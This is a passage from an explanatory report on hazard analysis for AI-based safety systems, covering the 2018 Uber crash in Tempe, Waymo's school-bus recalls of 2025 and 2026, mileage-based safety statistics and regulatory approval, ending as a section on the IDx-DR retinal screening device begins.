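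The method depends on the car identifying its situation correctly. When the researchers wrongly assigned results from clear days to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog became too optimistic, and even a small share of wrong assignments had a visible effect. The method also assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation. If engineers divide conditions only by weather and light, a faded stop sign in sunshine counts toward the clear-day average. They could also divide by the sign's condition, but each added division leaves less evidence per situation.

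The study does not derive an acceptable failure rate from a safety target, and it leaves combining several components to future work. It could still help a carmaker check requirements like those for the stop sign detector, as long as each trial is a complete approach to a sign rather than a single frame.

### A specification due for replacement

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, not a full International Standard. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and now lists it as due for revision.

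ISO had planned a second specification in several parts, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but abandoned that project on 16 March 2026. By then it had received a proposal for a full standard. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The general requirements will not depend on the type of AI or its application, and later parts can add detailed requirements for machine learning. Since June 2026, an ISO working group has been preparing a technical report that applies the 2024 specification to automotive examples.

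## The 2018 Uber test vehicle crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's recordings. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and tracked her until the car hit her at 39 mph.

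An engineer checking the car part by part would have found nothing broken. Two other methods start from the whole system, and neither requires a complete specification of the learned component.

### The last six seconds

To predict an object's path, Uber's software classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then combined a typical goal for that class with the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and started the prediction again.

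| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
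| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it could no longer do so.

The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In one place, the NTSB gives this as the reason the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Elsewhere, it says the software could recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk and might predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while their classification stayed the same. These explanations do not quite agree, but in both, the software did not treat a person on that stretch of road as likely to cross it.

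### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It did not alert the operator when the second began. After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

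The suppression began 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking immediately, without the one-second delay, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30 mph. The car was travelling at 43 mph about 22 metres from the point of impact, and Uber allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times as high, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. Immediate braking would therefore have made the collision less violent but probably not prevented it. Preventing it would have required the software to predict the pedestrian's path sooner.

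Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

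### The operator

With braking suppressed, the car depended on its operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the preceding curve. The driver probably had longer, about 2.7 seconds based on the published distances and braking rate. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the stopping time from the 3.9 seconds left before impact, but a braking car covers less ground in the same time than one at constant speed.

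Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. People are poor at watching for rare failures in automation, and they become less attentive as it gets more reliable, a tendency investigators call automation complacency.

### Uber's safety organisation

The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It lists poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it lists are Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

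Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations filled the safety manager's role but had no experience in safety management. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's videos before the crash.

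Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with these changes:

| At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|
| The software ignored earlier positions when an object's class changed | It kept them |
| It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | It could predict such a crossing |
| It suppressed emergency braking for one second | It braked without this delay, even if only to soften an impact |
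| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Volvo's emergency braking was on |
| One operator, with occasional video checks | Two operators, with a camera that alerted an inattentive driver and the supervisor |
| No safety division | A safety department independent of development |
| Speeds up to 45 mph | Speeds up to 25 mph |

Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would prevent other crashes, because Uber's engineers knew what had gone wrong in this one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking, but by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph.

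### Starting from the loss

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook on the method's main assumption, which is that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed."

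The analysis has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses that it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. The team turns each hazard round to get a safety constraint.
2. The team draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives.
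3. For each control action, the team looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. The team works out scenarios that could explain each unsafe action.

The following analysis of the Uber car is an illustrative reconstruction from the NTSB's facts. It is not Uber's analysis or a published one.

| Element | Entry for the Uber car |
|---|---|
| Loss | A road user is killed or injured |
| Hazard | The car is too close to stop for a person who is in its path or about to enter it |
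| Safety constraint | The car must always be able to stop for such a person |
| Controllers | The driving software and the operator, who can both brake, and the managers, who set rules for the operators |
| Feedback | Perception reports for the software, a view of the road and alerts for the operator, videos for the managers |

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For braking, these might be:

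- The software does not brake when a person is walking towards the car's lane.
- It brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes too late, when the person is already in the lane.
- It releases the brakes too soon, before the person has left the lane.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two broad groups of scenarios for step 4. In one, the controller itself acts unsafely. For the first item in the list, the software might treat the person as stationary because reclassifying her erased her earlier positions, predict that she will travel along the lane because it has classified her as a vehicle, or wait for the operator. In the other group, the controller acts correctly but the action does not take effect. For instance, the brake controller might receive conflicting commands from Uber's software and Volvo's.

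The team would repeat the exercise for the operator and the managers. The operator might fail to brake because she is looking at a phone and no alert has sounded. Managers might leave her in the job because nobody has watched the videos. An FMEA of the car's components would not ordinarily include either scenario.

### From an unsafe action to a requirement

The scenario in which the software loses a person's earlier positions leads to a requirement on perception. At 45 mph, the car covers 20 metres a second. Under the braking limits in force at the time of the crash, it needed about 42 metres to stop. If the software takes half a second to react, which is an assumption, the total comes to 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds at that speed. The requirement might read:

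*When an object is moving towards the car's lane, the perception software shall report its position and velocity from at least 52 metres away, and shall keep its earlier positions if its class changes.*

The software did not determine that Herzberg was fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the time required.

This requirement, like Salay and Czarnecki's obstacle requirement, does not mention pedestrians, but it also covers movement. Testers can check it with a dummy, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. The part about keeping earlier positions is especially easy to specify because it concerns a rule that Uber's engineers chose and later changed.

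To complete the requirement, the team still has to decide how often the software may miss an object and what the car should do about a plastic bag blowing towards its lane. The team can use STPA to identify what information the driving software needs and by when, but must still show that a learned component provides it.

### Deviations in what the software reports

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, work in the other direction, from perception errors to their effects. They point out that the decision software must treat the reported surroundings as true because it has no other source to check them against. If the report is wrong, a decision that would be correct for the reported surroundings can therefore endanger someone.

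The two researchers adapted HAZOP's guide words. They dropped "before" and "after", which concern sequence, and reinterpreted the rest. "No" now means a missed object, "as well as" means a false detection, and "other than" means a wrong class. They added "intermittent" for an object that the system detects in some images but not in others, or whose class keeps changing.

An analyst describes a driving scenario, picks one piece of reported information, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and applies each guide word to it. For each deviation, the analyst records any hazard, its consequences and possible causes, and any safety requirement needed.

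Molloy and McDermid themselves apply "late" and "intermittent" to the Tempe crash. The other two rows below are a reconstruction from the timeline.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Other than | The software classed Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" | It expected her to move along a lane or stay still |
| Intermittent | Her class changed repeatedly | The software discarded her earlier positions each time |
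| Less (applied to speed) | The software treated her as stationary while she was walking | It did not expect her to enter the car's lane |
| Late | The software first placed her fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact | The car could no longer steer round her or stop |

Molloy and McDermid say the late deviation was that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the software classified her as a bicycle at that moment and never identified her as a pedestrian. "Late" is still an accurate label because the software had only just predicted the collision.

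"No" is missing from the table because the system detected her throughout. A test that counted only undetected objects would have recorded a success.

Many deviations are harmless. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing lorry, but the error would have disappeared as the car drove on. Whether a deviation is dangerous depends on the rest of the system. An analyst who looked only at the error rate of Uber's classifier would not have known that the system erased Herzberg's earlier positions each time her classification changed.

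Molloy and McDermid consider STPA useful for the whole vehicle but prefer their own method for perception, where the main concern is the flow of information. The two methods also complement each other, because STPA helps explain why a late report matters and their method's guide words prompt the team to look for ways a report could be wrong. The researchers illustrate their method with a partial analysis of lane keeping and following distance, and say that its overlapping guide words may need simplifying after more use.

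### How the methods compare

Causal analysis based on systems theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for investigating accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that CAST uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, so investigators can reuse an existing STPA after an accident.

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) includes a CAST analysis of the Tempe crash. Stanton wrote the guide for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. It appeared eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, so Stanton could not use the Board's conclusions.

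*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, compared eight investigation methods by applying them to the crash. The methods included CAST and fault trees but not FMEA or HAZOP. Only CAST and AcciMap covered all six levels of the system, from equipment up to government. AcciMap, a diagram that links contributing factors across those levels, also covered six of seven principles of how accidents happen, more than any other method. The researchers recommended it for road investigations.

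This result is little evidence of which method is best for finding hazards in a new car. The researchers rated the methods using their own judgement and their own analyses of a crash that had already happened. They took the levels and the principles from Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and acknowledge that AcciMap's high score on the principles is perhaps unsurprising.

Developers have also used STPA during design. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports that STPA was effective for deriving detailed safety constraints on a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental. Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, uses STPA alongside fault trees and FMEA. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says only that STPA "may be better able" than traditional methods to reveal dangerous interactions. These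 are developers' judgements about their own projects, not measurements of how many more hazards STPA finds.

Researchers have also compared hazard analysis methods directly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, cites a study that applied HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a fourth method to automatic emergency braking. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) concerns safety-critical software in general. Even careful hazard counts from such studies would have to be interpreted cautiously, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check them against, and one team might use five rows for a hazard that another team records in one.

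### Would anyone have found the hazard beforehand?

A team working in 2017 would have had hundreds of rows in its hazard analysis and no way of knowing which one described the hazard that would kill someone, though the right row is easy to find after a crash. Uber's record might also have drawn the team's attention to other hazards. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, which could easily have seemed reassuring.

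The objection is strongest for the changes of class. To find that problem, somebody had to ask what would happen if an object's class kept changing, and know that the software ignored the object's earlier positions after each change. The word "intermittent" prompts that question, but it was not among HAZOP's standard guide words. Molloy and McDermid added it because of experience with perception failures, and they published four years after the crash, so the crash may have influenced their choice of the word that fits it best.

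The objection is much weaker for the other parts of the accident. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Supervisors had caught 18 operators using phones. Uber's engineers had deliberately suppressed emergency braking and knew that Volvo's system was off. Researchers had studied automation complacency for decades. A team that listed "the operator does not brake" as an unsafe action could have listed phone use as a cause without any special foresight.

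A fair test would give the 2017 design to teams that had never heard of the crash and see what they found. But finding the hazard would not have been enough, because Uber already knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks, and it relied on the operator to deal with them. An STPA could have shown how much depended on the operator's attention, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager to act on the result.

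## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In the Tempe crash, Uber relied on an operator to catch what its software missed. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so its software has to obey traffic law by itself. While children get on or off, a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm, and the law requires drivers who meet it to stop and stay stopped. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while their signals were still active.

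### Incidents in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely there had been others.

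School districts already knew of other incidents. Atlanta's public schools had reported six since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district in Texas documented 19. In one of these, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody was hurt in any of the incidents.

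The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children were boarding and leaving buses. This is an ordinary risk control that restricts the operational design domain by time of day. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept driving during those hours. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that the district's police chief told CNN the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

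### Why the cars moved off

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. Its account of the cause appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had features to stop them from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The failure then ran as follows:

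1. The car recognised a school bus with its signals on, and stopped or began to stop.
2. The new prediction method led it to conclude that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle.
3. The rule against impeding priority vehicles told it to move.
4. The duty to stay stopped did not take precedence, so the car drove on.

The car had detected the bus and responded to it, so this was not a perception failure. The second step was mistaken, since a bus that is unloading children is not waiting for anyone to clear the road, and a better predictor would have made that mistake less often. But every predictor is sometimes wrong, and a driver's duty at a school bus depends on the lights and the stop arm, whatever the bus is about to do. If the software had given that duty precedence over its prediction, the wrong prediction would have been harmless. In ISO 21448's terms, the missing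 order of precedence was a functional insufficiency in the specification, and the encounters that led to wrong predictions were its triggering conditions.

Waymo's remedy matches this diagnosis. The new software no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of staying stationary for a school bus. As a requirement, it might read:

*While a school bus for which the car must stop is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, the car shall remain stationary, and no rule about keeping traffic moving shall override this.*

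Texas law requires drivers to stop for the school bus and remain stopped, which already specifies most of what the car must do. Nobody could write such a specification for "recognise every pedestrian". But a law addressed to drivers has no effect on a car's software until engineers turn it into a requirement that outranks the car's other goals and test each release against it. To test it in a simulator, an engineer can leave the bus's lights flashing for several minutes, vary the car's prediction of what the bus will do next, and check that the car doesn't move. If Waymo ran a test like this on the August software, the result did not prevent the release.

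The cars already had the rule about priority vehicles before August, but it had not produced this behaviour. Like the higher flow rate in the syringe pump example, the change to the predictor made an older part of the design unsafe without altering it. An engineer who reviewed only the predictor might have found it more accurate on average and approved it.

In the recall report, Waymo accepts that passing a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but points out that the car's sensors and its ability to avoid people kept working. This is a fair argument that few of these encounters would lead to injury. It is weakest when a child is about to step out from behind the bus, which is when the law is most needed, because the bus may hide the child from the car's sensors as well as from a human driver.

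Reports of two later Waymo recalls describe the same kind of gap between recognising something and acting on it. One is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and the other is *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about filings from November 2026.

| Recall | What the car recognised | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A school bus with its signals on | Drove on to avoid impeding a priority vehicle |
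| May 2026 | A flooded lane that might be impassable, on a faster road | Slowed down but did not always stop |
| November 2026 | A police officer's signal to stop | Stopped, then drove on after passing traffic hid the officer, and collided with another vehicle |

In the third case, the software needed a rule that an officer's order still applies while the officer is out of sight. That rule is as easy to write down as the school bus rule.

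### After the remedy

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send out the correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. All the affected cars had it by 17 November, so none still needed it when the company filed the recall three weeks later.

At least four more violations followed the update, bringing the total recorded in Austin to at least two dozen by late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated the Tempe crash, began its own inquiry that month.

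One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened on a five-lane street in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

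Changing the order of two rules could not have prevented this, because the duty to stay stopped applies only if the car detects that the signals are on. Here its software was uncertain, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. To cover this case, a hazard analysis would have to treat the assistant as one of the car's controllers, and establish what the assistant could see and what the car should do when the assistant's answer conflicts with its own sensors. The car's ability to recognise the signals may also have needed improvement. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin school district in December to discuss collecting data on buses' light patterns.

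On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed.

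The query covers 2,895 vehicles, while the recall covered 3,067. RTTNews (2026) reports that Waymo updated "all 2,895" affected vehicles, but Waymo's recall report gives 3,067 for the same update. The recall figure counts the cars that had the faulty software in late 2025. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that it counts only those still in service a year later, which would mean 172 have left the fleet. The query concerns only Waymo's fifth-generation system, not every car the company runs.

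The number of incidents that "most" refers to is also hard to determine. All six reported Atlanta cases, and most of the cases Austin had recorded by January 2026, came before 17 November 2025. NHTSA's majority must therefore include incidents from later in 2026 or incidents that Waymo reported privately. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, the agency has kept both the manufacturer's count and the total confidential.

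The update could have improved the cars' behaviour even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. Suppose NHTSA counted 10 incidents in that time and 15 over the next 30 weeks of school. Sixty per cent of the incidents would have come after the update, although the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. To judge the change properly, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met stopped buses in each period.

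Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that the company also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that is updated over time. The absence of citations is encouraging if true, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. The first known event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

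### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

Waymo aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk", the principle behind ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The phrase sets no numerical threshold, so Waymo has to decide what counts as unreasonable and what evidence would show that a release is good enough.

Waymo's published account of its safety process dates from 2020. After the hazard analysis, engineers test the system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). Before approving a deployment, the company holds a readiness review to compare the results with a set of metrics. Afterwards, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, it monitors whether the cars still meet those metrics.

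According to the recall papers, Waymo's Field Safety Committee can order an urgent software change or restrict where the cars drive, while a Safety Board decides whether to file a recall. Before deciding on the school bus recall, the board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses.

A hazard analysis could have listed "moves off while the bus is still loading" long before any Waymo car did it. Simulation could have repeated that encounter for each new release, if it ran the real prediction software. Engineers monitoring the cars on the road noticed in October that they were passing more buses, but 56 days went by between the first known event and the last car's update. None of these incidents involved a collision, so the August software would have met a release criterion based only on crashes.

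Waymo has also had trouble confirming that a freeway remedy works. Its committee took the cars off freeways in spring 2026 after some had driven into construction zones, and NHTSA (2026) records that freeway driving resumed on 25 June, nine days after a software update began. Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed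 another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles.

### What the miles can settle

A company with a large fleet can try to show that its cars are safe by driving them and counting what happens. The limits of this method follow from a short calculation. If an event occurs at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

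e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

After 100 million miles without a death, for instance, the true rate could still be as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. It calls this an accident rate, but the table it belongs to shows that it counts deaths. It also gives about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Over 200 million miles, average human drivers would have about these totals:

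| Event | Human rate | Expected in 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 2.1 per million miles | 420 |
| Death | 1.34 per 100 million miles | 2.7 |

Two hundred million miles is enough to compare rates of ordinary crashes, but not deaths. If Waymo had 210 crashes, half the expected number, the statistical uncertainty would be about 14 per cent either way, far too little to explain the difference. For deaths, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 7 per cent chance of driving that far without one. If there were none, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate.

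Waymo needs to drive about 224 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to 1.34. It has probably driven that far by now. At its October 2025 pace of two million miles a week, it would have reached about 275 million miles by late November 2026, which gives a bound of 1.1. The target is harder to meet if it is based on the rate from another year, such as 1.13 in 2018.

The calculation also depends on which deaths are counted. Wilkins wrote in December 2025 that Waymo had yet to cause a death, but the national rate includes all road deaths, regardless of fault. A fair comparison has to count every death in a crash that involved a Waymo car. One such death would raise the bound at 275 million miles from 1.1 to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3. The national rate also includes driving on rural highways and in bad weather, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis that operate mainly in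 cities.

Software updates are a more basic problem, because adding up all the miles assumes that the same system drove them. The August release was in wide use for about 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could only support an upper bound of 17 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate. No release is in use long enough for its death count to show that it is safe, so the total is useful only if each new version is at least as safe as the last, and one version was worse around school buses.

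Miles are also the wrong unit for a hazard that arises only in particular encounters. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose the number is 3,000. To show that fewer than one encounter in a million ends with a car hitting a child, the company would need three million encounters without a collision, which would take 1,000 weeks of school, or more than 25 years. It could show in one week that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in a violation, if somebody checked the recording of every encounter.

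Road data can therefore show how often the cars have common crashes or break a rule that someone monitors. Waymo has to rely on hazard analysis and tests aimed at the particular hazard for questions that road data can't answer, such as how often a rare encounter kills someone or what the next software release will do.

### The comparison with human drivers

The evidence on common crashes favours Waymo. Its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks in 2024, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results as 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

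Insurance claims show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers in the same areas. Some of that advantage could come from Waymo's cars being newer, so the study also compared them with recent human-driven models that have driver assistance. Waymo's cars still had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury.

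*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, without using mileage or rates. If one type of crash falls faster than the total, it will make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. This method avoids the need for a fair human rate per mile, but it can't show how much safer the cars are. The paper reports that its results point in the same direction as those of the rate studies. NPR also reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

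Together these are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same cities. They provide almost no evidence about school buses, because crash statistics don't include violations without a collision.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has claimed that its cars are also better than human drivers around school buses. He noted that human drivers in Austin used to pass stopped school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. That is about 5,000 violations in half a school year, the period in which Waymo's cars committed two dozen. Waymo's total is about 0.5 per cent of the human total, so its cars did better only if they accounted for more than 0.5 per cent of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. Peña's statement doesn't include that share.

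The comparison with human drivers is also of limited use in choosing a remedy. Human drivers pass stopped buses because they are distracted, impatient or ignorant of the law, which a software update can't fix, but Waymo's cars did so because of a rule that its engineers could change in a few weeks. A risk that is so easy to remove is harder to call reasonable, even if human drivers create a larger one.

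### Who checks the risk analysis

NHTSA does not approve new vehicles or driving systems in advance. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and that it investigates possible defects afterwards. Waymo therefore did not have to show the regulator a hazard analysis or a safety case before its cars began to encounter school buses. NHTSA can demand documents once an inquiry is open, and in December 2025 it sent Waymo a detailed list of questions. It opened another inquiry after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. In that inquiry, NHTSA is asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, which is much harder to write as a requirement than stopping for a bus.

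States can act sooner because they control access to their roads. California has restricted Waymo's use of the state's freeways and will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

UN rules require a safety check before a vehicle is sold. Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a manufacturer to give an approval authority its safety concept and an analysis of hazards from both faults and normal operation. The regulation lists FMEA, fault trees and STPA as suitable methods, and the authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety. UN working groups have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that would require a safety case. The US does not take part in the UN approval system.

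Approval before sale might not have caught the school bus problem, because the behaviour appeared in an update to cars already carrying passengers. A separate UN rule, Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. To do this for the August release, Waymo would have had to recognise that a new way of predicting other vehicles' movements could affect how long a car waits for a school bus.

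## A retinal screening device and the FDA's performance targets

Unlike Waymo, the maker of a new type of diagnostic device usually has to show a regulator its hazard analysis in advance. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence before the device goes on sale. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The paper reports the trial behind the decision, and the manufacturer, IDx, funded that trial.

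Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a disease called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 people in the US lose some of their sight to it each year. Treatment works best early, before patients notice symptoms, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets a family doctor's staff do the screening during an ordinary visit.

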